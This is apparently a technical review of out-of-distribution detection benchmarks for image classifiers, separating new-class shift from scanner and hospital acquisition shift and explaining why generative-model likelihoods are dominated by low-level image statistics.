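# Semantic and low-level differences in out-of-distribution benchmarks, and when scanner or hospital differences are worth detecting

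## What an out-of-distribution benchmark measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary image classifier returns one of its labels for every image, even when none fits, and often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% on average. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags suspicious inputs so a person can deal with them.

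Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own chest radiographs, with three labels: pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and healthy. It then receives an image of an ordinary pneumonia taken at another hospital, on a different manufacturer's machine and with different contrast. A second image, taken on its own machine, shows sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that none of the three labels covers. The classifier may well label the pneumonia correctly, but any label it gives the sarcoidosis will be wrong. Both images differ from the training data, and a detector might flag either, both or neither. Many standard benchmarks cannot distinguish between such detectors, because their outliers differ from the training data both in how the images were taken and in what they show.

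### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Images from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from another source, and researchers disagree about which differences should count.

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class. The score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and a low MSP marks an image as suspicious. Many later detectors are also post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from an already trained classifier without retraining it. Some use the classifier's outputs, as MSP does. Others use the image's features, the internal numbers that the network computes before its outputs, and measure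 how far these lie from the features of the training images. A separate family trains a generative model and uses its likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an image. This likelihood can be higher for outliers than for inliers.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random inlier, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain.

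A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose three inliers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.9, where higher means more outlying. That makes six pairs of one outlier and one inlier. The outlier at 0.9 beats all three inliers. The outlier at 0.5 beats the inliers at 0.1 and 0.3 but loses to the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Papers differ on whether a high score means "in" or "out". Reversing the scale changes nothing, so long as the comparison reverses with it.)

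The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed system needs one. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector in the example catches both outliers but wrongly flags one inlier in three. With 0.7, it flags no inliers but misses one outlier. The chosen threshold is the system's operating point, and the same AUROC is compatible with good and bad operating points. The AUROC also does not show why the outliers scored high. If both outliers in the example were sarcoidosis cases from another hospital, 0.83 could reflect the disease, the scanner or both.

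### Four names for two kinds of difference

Semantic shift means the input shows a class or condition absent from the training labels, as the sarcoidosis image does. Low-level shift means a change in pixel statistics such as texture, noise, contrast, sharpness or colour, regardless of what the image shows.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images x changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_new(x), while the probability of each label y given an image stays the same, P_train(y|x) = P_new(y|x). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives this definition and lists differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes of the shift in medicine.

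That list shows that covariate shift is broader than low-level shift. It includes most low-level shifts, but also changes of pose, background or patient group. Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, changes the setting but not the species. In medicine, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) counts a child's chest radiograph as a covariate shift for a model trained on adults. A child's ribcage differs from an adult's even when the same machine takes both images.

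Acquisition shift is the medical form of low-level shift, caused by a change of scanner, protocol, stain or site. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate it from changes in the patients by adding a variable z for the patient's true anatomy, which is not observed directly and which the image x measures imperfectly. A population shift changes P(z), the mix of anatomies, while an acquisition shift changes P(x|z), the way a given anatomy turns into pixels. In their example, a model learns from research scans made on a 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of older patients, and is then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The model faces an acquisition shift from the change of scanner and a population shift from the change in patients' ages. Acquisition shift can also include changes that aren't clearly low-level. *RadEdit* (2023) counts patient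 positioning and markings on the image among the things that a new scanner or protocol alters.

Castro and colleagues' extra variable helps explain why a "label-preserving" change can still alter P(y|x). A new scanner cannot change whether the patient has pneumonia, but it can change what a given grey level means. If the new machine renders healthy tissue as brightly as the old one rendered inflamed tissue, the correct label for the same pixels is now different, so P(y|x) has changed and the formula for covariate shift no longer holds. Castro and colleagues match covariate shift only to their population shift and classify scanner changes separately as domain shift. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely and calls any scanner change covariate shift.

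Semantic shift has its own complication, because a new class nearly always brings new pixels with it. The distribution of images is a sum over classes, P(x) = Σ P(x|y)P(y), so adding a class whose images look different changes P(x) as well. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same point in a line of their survey. Not every definition in print respects it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, first define semantic shift as a change in labels with P(x) unchanged, which would describe someone relabelling the same pictures. Their later formulation works better. It divides an image's attributes into those that fix its category and those that can vary freely without changing it, and treats the two as separate axes. Crossing the axes gives four cases:

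| | Class seen in training | New class |
|---|---|---|
| **Same image source** | A new pneumonia from the home hospital; an unused CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck | Sarcoidosis on the home machine; a CIFAR-10 dog, for a classifier that never saw the dog class |
| **New image source** | Pneumonia on another hospital's machine; a painting of an ostrich, for a classifier trained on photographs that include ostriches | Sarcoidosis on another hospital's machine; a photographed house number, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 |

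CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them trucks, birds and dogs.

Real data fit these cells less neatly than the examples suggest. According to *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), two large public collections of chest radiographs, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14, differ in both technology and patients, although they look like one task at two sites.

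Whether a difference counts as semantic shift or covariate shift also depends on how the labels were chosen. A classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) observe in *ImageNet-OOD*, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual animal. In medicine, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a new disease in a pandemic as an example of covariate shift, because the patient population changes, whereas Hong and colleagues call any disease outside the label set a semantic shift. The first reading is reasonable for a classifier with the labels "healthy" and "abnormal", and the second for one that lists pneumonias by cause.

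### How two datasets become a benchmark

Researchers rarely collect outliers specifically for a benchmark. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and took their outliers from SUN, a collection of scene photographs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated the two with an AUROC of 95%.

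That became the usual method. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as common practice to treat one whole dataset as in-distribution and several others that share none of its classes as out-of-distribution. The updated benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), shows the steps. For CIFAR-10, it uses the 50,000 official training images for training and keeps 9,000 test images as inliers. The near-OOD outliers, which resemble the training data, come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small pictures of objects. The far-OOD outliers differ plainly and include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because their content overlaps with CIFAR-10's classes. This ensures that the outliers belong to new classes, but it does not match their texture, sharpness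 or colour to those of CIFAR-10.

The house numbers come from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), and CIFAR-10 versus SVHN is one of the field's most familiar tests. It moves from the top-left cell of the table to the bottom-right, because the subject changes from animals and vehicles to digits and the pictures change from varied object photographs to close crops of signs on buildings. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each stage of a CIFAR-10 network responds to different outliers. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same early-layer responses as ordinary test images and diverged only later in the network. SVHN already produced very different responses in the early layers, which mostly process edges and texture. With plain MSP, their network separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 0.94. A detector could reach that score by responding either to the absence of any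 known object or to the look of street-camera pixels.

The near-OOD group is meant to remove this ambiguity, and Yang, Wang and colleagues state that it contains only semantic shift. That is plausible for CIFAR-100. It is harder to accept for their handwritten-digit benchmark, where typeface letters and pictures of clothing count as near-OOD because they share a similar background style. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the classes too varied for a semantic grouping, so they sorted outlier sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. In that grouping, "far" means "easy for current detectors", and a dataset can be easy to detect because of low-level pixel differences.

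Another way to build a test is to split a single dataset by class, train on some classes and hold out the rest. Researchers call this open-set recognition. This approach keeps the image source nearly constant but requires training a new classifier for each split.

### Three questions behind one score

"Is this image out-of-distribution?" can stand for at least three different questions.

New-class detection counts an image as an outlier only if its class is missing from the training labels. By this definition, the sarcoidosis image is an outlier, but the pneumonia image from an outside hospital is not.

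*Is this a new source?* This question is about where the image came from, whatever it shows. The pneumonia image from an outside source is an outlier, and the sarcoidosis image from the home machine is not, except to the extent that the disease itself changes the pixels.

Failure detection aims to identify the images that a particular classifier gets wrong. Those images count as outliers and the rest as inliers. The sarcoidosis image is always an outlier because the classifier has no class for it. The outside pneumonia is an outlier only if the classifier misreads it. A faint pneumonia from the home hospital is also an outlier if the classifier misses it, even though neither its source nor its class is new.

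In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems, and tested the same score on both. Their out-of-distribution test did not distinguish new classes from new data sources.

A detector's score may match none of the three. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that MSP and similar scores measure how unsure the classifier is among its known labels, while feature-based detectors measure distance from the training images in the features the classifier learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs landed among the cats, and a standard feature-distance score reached an AUROC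 of 0.537, barely above chance. The detector failed on the new-class question, but it might still do very well on outliers with unfamiliar texture.

### The dispute

Nearly everyone agrees that a detector should flag the sarcoidosis, but they disagree about the pneumonia from another hospital. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) argues that the outliers of practical interest differ in meaning, and it criticises benchmarks that simply treat another dataset as OOD. Zhang and colleagues likewise want a blurry dog recognised as a dog. Their full-spectrum evaluation requires detectors to reject new classes but accept images of the training classes taken under changed conditions (covariate-shifted ID images). Their formal definition fits poorly with this requirement, because it counts a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training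 distribution has almost none. Images of ordinary patients would meet that definition if the scanner stamped a new mark on every one.

Other researchers hold that changed conditions usually make a model less accurate, so a system should reject such inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues call this controversial in general but accept it for high-risk uses such as medical image classification. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that learned to recognise traffic by day and now drives at night, where the objects are familiar but the model may perform worse. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of the term and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all. The disagreement is also practical, because semantic and low-level differences often occur together in use. *Tracking the Discriminative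 Axis* (2026) studies streams of images in which a change of weather affects known and unknown objects alike, so a detector that flags whatever looks unusual will flag the known objects too.

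## Mathematical reasons low-level statistics dominate an image's likelihood

A detector built on a generative model can be trained without class labels. It learns only which images are probable, so whether it responds to objects or to texture depends on which features most affect an image's likelihood. In small photographs, these are mostly smoothness, contrast and local texture.

### What a likelihood is, and why a low one should mark an outlier

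A generative model assigns a density p(x) to every possible image x. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, so x is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Probability is density added up over a region, so a region of very high density can still have almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

Training adjusts the model until the training images have the highest possible average log-density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, write out what this achieves:

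KL(p* ‖ p) = −E[log p(x)] − H(p*)

Here p* is the true distribution of the images, E is the average over that distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from p*. H(p*) is the entropy of p*, roughly how varied and unpredictable its images are. The entropy does not depend on the model, so raising the average log-density lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

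The total probability over all possible images must equal 1, so a model that concentrates density on the training images has less left for other images. Images unlike the training data should therefore get a low likelihood. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a detector based on this principle, which fits a density to the inputs and makes no prediction where that density is low.

### The house-number result

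Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network made of invertible steps that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, which should look like random Gaussian noise. Because every step is invertible, the likelihood can be computed exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. Researchers usually report the likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

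Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN's house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats (the same quantity measured with natural logarithms). Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers than to new pictures of the animals and vehicles it was trained on, a result known as the likelihood paradox.

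When trained on pictures of clothing, Glow also rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, and when trained on celebrity faces, it rated house numbers as more likely than faces. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models did not prevent this. However, a model trained on SVHN rated CIFAR-10 images as less likely than SVHN images. Images of one constant colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

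The volume term seemed to be the cause, since it was higher for SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a constant-volume version of Glow, in which that term is the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. They expanded log p(x) to second order around an average image x₀, on the assumption that both datasets share that average, which is roughly true. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

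E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)}

where Σ is the covariance of a dataset's pixels around x₀. If log p curves downwards at x₀, as a Gaussian does at its peak, the dataset with less spread gets the higher average likelihood. SVHN's pixel variance is smaller than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels, and for the constant-volume flow the difference becomes

(1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

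Here σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and the α's depend on the network's weights. The α's appear only as squares, so no choice of weights can make the expression negative. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. They confirmed the prediction by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

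The expansion is crude, as they admit, and the result holds only for constant-volume flows. If it carries over to medical images, a scanner that produced flatter, lower-contrast radiographs would raise their likelihood, so the model would score them as more normal.

### The typical set

A one-sided threshold on density can fail even for a simple Gaussian. The log-density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so it peaks at the origin. However, the squared length ‖x‖² of a random sample is close to d. With d = 3,072, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the origin, because the volume near the origin is negligible. Their log-density is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats below the peak. A point at the origin has the highest density of any input but is a clear outlier, since the Gaussian would practically never produce a sample near it.

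Information theorists call the region where samples actually fall the typical set. Its members have a negative log-density close to the entropy of the distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing for membership directly. Their test takes a batch of M images and computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H(p) |

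The typicality test flags a batch of images if its average negative log-likelihood is too far from the model's entropy, H(p), in either direction. H(p) was estimated from the training images, and the threshold was set by resampling held-out images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did worse on CIFAR-100, flagging about 20% of batches even when each had 150 images. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images and faces peaked at almost the same value, so no threshold on likelihood could separate them. The test is also limited by needing batches, because a radiologist wants to know about one patient's image.

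Results from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, support part of this account. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out the highest-density images. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, even when the training data contained none. Ordinary samplers do not produce such images, just as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near the origin, where its density is highest.

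The thin shell describes photographs less well than it describes Gaussian samples. Typical samples from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian have nearly the same log-density, with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the log-probabilities of natural images. They found that both the log-probability and the local dimensionality (the number of directions in which an image can change and remain plausible) vary significantly with image content. A test that compares an image's log-probability with a single typical value must therefore allow for a wide range of normal values.

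*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses that variation to explain why a model can assign high density to simple outliers yet never generate them. It proposes that the density around these images is concentrated on a region of few dimensions, which therefore holds little probability. Its detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of local dimension, and clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

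### Entropy, and whether a better model would help

An exact identity puts the contrast argument and the typical-set argument on the same footing. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take it from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For inliers P, outliers Q and a model p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A positive result means that inliers are more likely on average, which a detector needs. The term KL(Q ‖ p) always helps, because it measures how badly the model fits the outliers. The entropies help only if the outliers are more varied than the inliers. When the outliers are simpler, such as house numbers compared with photographs of animals, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh the other terms.

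Suppose a model perfectly fits P, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the outlier distribution Q is the same except that its variance is 0.8 in each dimension. In the inliers' average log-likelihood minus the outliers', KL(Q ‖ p) contributes +36 nats and the entropy difference contributes −343 nats, so the outliers are about 307 nats *more* likely on average. A test that also flagged unusually high likelihoods would easily detect them, since 307 nats is almost eight standard deviations of the inliers' log-density.

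Researchers dispute whether real image models fail for this reason. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which tests the noise vector that a flow recovers from an image rather than the image's density, notes a rival view that attributes the failure to errors in the fitted model. The identity could support this view. If a source of animal and vehicle photographs can never produce a house number, a perfect model gives house numbers zero density, so KL(Q ‖ p) is infinite and the paradox disappears. The high likelihood of SVHN would then be an error in the fitted model.

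Better modelling may not remove the paradox, however. Kim and Yoon cite proofs that it can persist even with a perfect density estimate. One reason is that density depends on how the data are encoded. Storing each pixel as its square root doesn't change the picture, but it multiplies the density by a factor that varies between images, so it can change which of two images has the higher density.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that fitting the data well can conflict with detecting outliers. A bell curve centred on the data models them exactly, but detection is best when the centre moves towards minus infinity, where the fit is infinitely bad. A curve centred that far left slopes steadily downwards across the data, which is ideal for ranking outliers that lie to the right. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a model of a classifier's features, where detection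 improved steadily as they degraded the fit. They also report that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can fail catastrophically as a detector.

### Where the likelihood comes from inside the network

Entropy explains how simple images can receive high likelihoods, but not which properties of a photograph most affect the likelihood a trained network assigns. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*. They hypothesise that convolutional networks, which process an image through small local windows, learn local regularities common to all natural images, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to match, and that these regularities dominate the likelihood whatever the training set.

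A simple score sums, over all pixels in an image, the log frequency of each pixel's difference from the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Although this score does not model objects, it had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihood from a full Glow model across SVHN and CIFAR-10 images. For small Glow models limited to 8 × 8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

The training set hardly mattered either. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection of small web pictures, ranked images almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.96 between every pair of models. A model trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images in largely the same order as one trained only on animals and vehicles, so their rankings can depend only slightly on the classes each was trained on.

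To separate content from texture, Schirrmeister and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The hybrid looks much more like the image that supplied the phases, because phases determine where edges and shapes appear. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. This is the cleanest of their experiments because it changes what the picture shows without changing the strength of each frequency.

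Architecture accounts for some of the effect. When trained on the clothing pictures, a version of Glow with fully connected blocks, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, was a worse density model than the convolutional version, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. But it detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 81%, against 15% for the convolutional version.

Finally, they split the likelihood by network scale. Glow processes an image in three stages. After each of the first two it sets aside part of the output (z₁, then z₂) and passes the rest on to a coarser stage, which ends in z₃. The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions:

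log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

Each c is the log-density of that stage's z plus that stage's volume term. Swapping z₃ between two images and running the network backwards produced images whose object came from whichever image supplied z₃. But c₁ and c₂ varied over a much larger range than c₃, so they dominated the total. Between models trained on different datasets, the full likelihoods had a mean correlation of 0.99, while the last-stage contributions had a mean correlation of only 0.26. The full likelihood therefore includes a part that depends on the training classes, but the larger variation in c₁ and c₂ hides it.

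### How a large spread hides a real difference

A short calculation shows how completely a signal can be buried. Suppose the outlier score is the negative log-likelihood, that inlier scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that outlier scores follow the same distribution shifted up by δ. The difference between a random outlier's score and a random inlier's score is then normal, with mean δ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

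AUROC = Φ( δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfamiliar object lowers an outlier's log-likelihood by 20 nats, while ordinary variation in texture and smoothness gives all scores a standard deviation of 300 nats. Then δ/(σ√2) is 20/424 ≈ 0.047, and the AUROC is 0.52, barely better than guessing. If the standard deviation falls to 10 nats, the ratio rises to 20/14.1 ≈ 1.41 and the AUROC to 0.92, even though the detector is no more sensitive to the object.

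The formula also reproduces results below chance. Suppose the outliers are smoother pictures, and the smoothness raises their log-likelihood by 400 nats while the new objects still lower it by 20. With the 300-nat spread, δ is −380 and the AUROC is 0.19. On a benchmark that used such outliers, the detector would appear unable to respond to new objects, even though their effect on the likelihood is present and only hidden by the larger effect of smoothness.

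### Subtracting the low-level part

The obvious remedy is to estimate the low-level contribution and take it away. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one Glow model on the inliers and another on Tiny Images, and scored each image by

log p_in(x) − log p_general(x)

Taking the ratio cancels whatever the two models share. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which differ obviously in pixel statistics, the AUROC rose from 8.8% to 93.9%. Against CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like CIFAR-10's but show other classes, it rose only from 51.7% to 66.8%, so the ratio remained a weak detector when the difference was mainly in the objects.

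Cancellation also requires the two models to treat low-level detail in the same way. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired the CIFAR-10 Glow model with a different type of general model, PixelCNN++, the SVHN figure was only 16.6%.

Scoring by the last stage c₃ alone, which needs no second model, reached 92.9% on SVHN and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. Training the inlier model to give Tiny Images a low likelihood brought the CIFAR-100 figure to about 85%, but this method uses examples of outliers, which partly specify in advance what counts as an outlier.

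Even when low-level statistics dominate a likelihood, it can be insensitive to a particular low-level change. In a small medical test in the same paper, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on one type of MRI scan from BRATS, a collection of brain-tumour images, and treated the three other types as outliers. The types differ in how they render tissue, so this is an acquisition difference. Raw likelihood scored 53.3%, close to chance. The ratio to the Tiny Images model scored 68.3%, and the ratio to a model trained on all four MRI types scored 78.3%.

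Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, replaced the general model with a file compressor. They found that the likelihood of an image fell as its compressed size grew, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, which makes it simpler, raised its likelihood step by step. Their score is

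S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension, where L(x) is the compressed size. A compressor implicitly assigns every image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, so S is also a likelihood ratio. With Glow it raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 figure overstates the method's performance because Serrà and colleagues took their inlier scores from the training images. The same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for unseen CIFAR-10 test images, which should score 0.5. Schirrmeister and colleagues re-ran the method with the PNG compressor and got 75.4% on SVHN and 57.3% on CIFAR-100.

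Variational autoencoders (VAEs) allow a similar subtraction within a single model. A VAE compresses an image into hidden variables and reconstructs it from them, and a hierarchical VAE stacks several layers of these variables. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* that the lowest layers learn generic detail and dominate the likelihood bound, partly because they have the most dimensions. They computed the bound twice, once normally and once with the variables in the lowest k layers predicted from the higher layers, and used the difference as the score. For clothing against digits, the AUROC rose from 0.268 to 0.984, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their best model reached 0.891. They chose the k that worked best for each outlier set, which a hospital could not do for a disease it had never seen.

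Havtorn and colleagues also note that the method assumes outliers differ in high-level features, and that it would likely fail if the difference lay in low-level statistics. In principle, the same is true of any score that cancels the low-level part well, because the cancellation that helps it detect new classes also makes it worse at detecting new scanners.

Remedies can also make detection fail in cases where it worked before. The AUROCs below come from Kim and Yoon's comparison of several remedies on one type of flow.

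| Score | CIFAR-10 v SVHN | CIFAR-10 v faces | Faces v CIFAR-10 | Digits v clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Input complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality (distance from the shell) | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.597 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity to training images alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

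The first dataset in each pair is the training set. Raw likelihood separates clothing from digits almost perfectly when the model is trained on digits, because clothing is more complex. The three corrections in the next rows all score below chance on that pair.

Kim and Yoon's method adds random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. Noise raises entropy, so it lowers the likelihood. A separate network, trained on ImageNet object classes, measures how similar the images look. When they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN improved slightly, from 0.992 to 0.994. They conclude that entropy rather than content governs the flow's likelihood. This also implies that the ImageNet network supplied nearly all the useful information here, which the last row supports.

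### Does "low-level" mean "high-frequency"?

Subtraction requires some way to say which part of an image is low-level, and spatial frequency looks like a natural choice. Slow changes in brightness across an image are low frequencies, while fine grain and sharp edges are high ones. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, build a formal definition on this split. They blur an image to get its low-frequency part x_L, and subtract this from the original to get the high-frequency part x_H. Then:

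- under semantic shift, P(x_L) changes while P(x_H | x_L) stays about the same;
- under covariate shift within one domain, P(x_H | x_L) changes while P(x_L) stays about the same.

Their detector models p(x_H | x_L), the probability of the fine detail given the coarse picture. This conditioning makes sense because the noise in a photograph often depends on how bright each area is.

Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, start from the opposite claim, that high frequencies carry the semantics because they contain object outlines, while low frequencies carry only background. They extract the high frequencies in nearly the same way, by subtracting a blurred copy from a greyscale image, and feed them to the generative model as an extra channel to focus it on content. Adding this channel to the complexity correction raised Glow's AUROC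 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.883 to 0.915. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.213 to 0.114, although raw likelihood had scored 0.890.

Both claims are only partly right, so neither works as a definition. Outlines and sensor noise are both high-frequency. A hairline fracture is a fine detail that changes the diagnosis, while a change in overall contrast alters the coarse picture without changing the diagnosis. Viviers and colleagues themselves want a method that responds to covariate shifts in every frequency band, including contrast adjustments, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that holds P(x_L) fixed. The Fourier swap suggests a better dividing line, between the amplitudes of the waves and their alignment, but this is also only a rough guide, since a disease that changes tissue texture would alter the amplitudes too.

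*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) proves that for almost any score φ(x), however it weights the parts of an image, there are two different outlier distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the inliers. Many different images share the same score, so one can make some of them more common and others rarer, in two different ways, without changing how often each score occurs. No threshold on φ can then tell Q₁, Q₂ and the inliers apart.

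The theorem guarantees that such distributions exist, but not that a new scanner and a new disease are such a pair for any particular detector. In their experiments, several standard detectors trained on CIFAR-10 separated inliers from outliers well. However, the scores for corrupted photographs, unfamiliar objects and other kinds of outlier overlapped heavily, and were much less useful for telling these kinds apart. Jaziri and colleagues therefore record several statistics at many noise levels of a diffusion model, so that coarse structure and fine detail show up separately, and use all of these statistics together to identify the type of shift.

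## Generative models tested on matched image sets

If low-level statistics dominate an image's likelihood, a detector that uses only those statistics should do well on the standard benchmarks and badly when inliers and outliers share them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) makes both comparisons with a new test, first on the standard dataset pairs and then on pairs chosen to look alike in texture and background.

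### The white-noise test

The test treats an image as a sequence, in which its d = 3,072 colour values follow one another row by row. The calculation then has four steps:

1. A model trained on inliers predicts each value x_t from the values before it.
2. Subtracting the prediction from x_t leaves a residual. Dividing this by its usual standard deviation gives T_t.
3. The autocorrelation at lag l is the average product of residuals that lie l places apart: ρ_l = (1/(d − l)) Σ T_t T_{t+l}.
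4. The score is Q = d Σ ρ_l², summed over the chosen lags, and a large Q marks an outlier.

For an inlier, the residuals should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with each other. If an early residual helped to predict a later one, the model would have failed to use some of the available information. An unfamiliar image doesn't follow the patterns the model relies on, so some structure remains in the residuals. When Wang and colleagues plotted the residuals of face photographs, the outline of the face was clearer with a model trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on faces.

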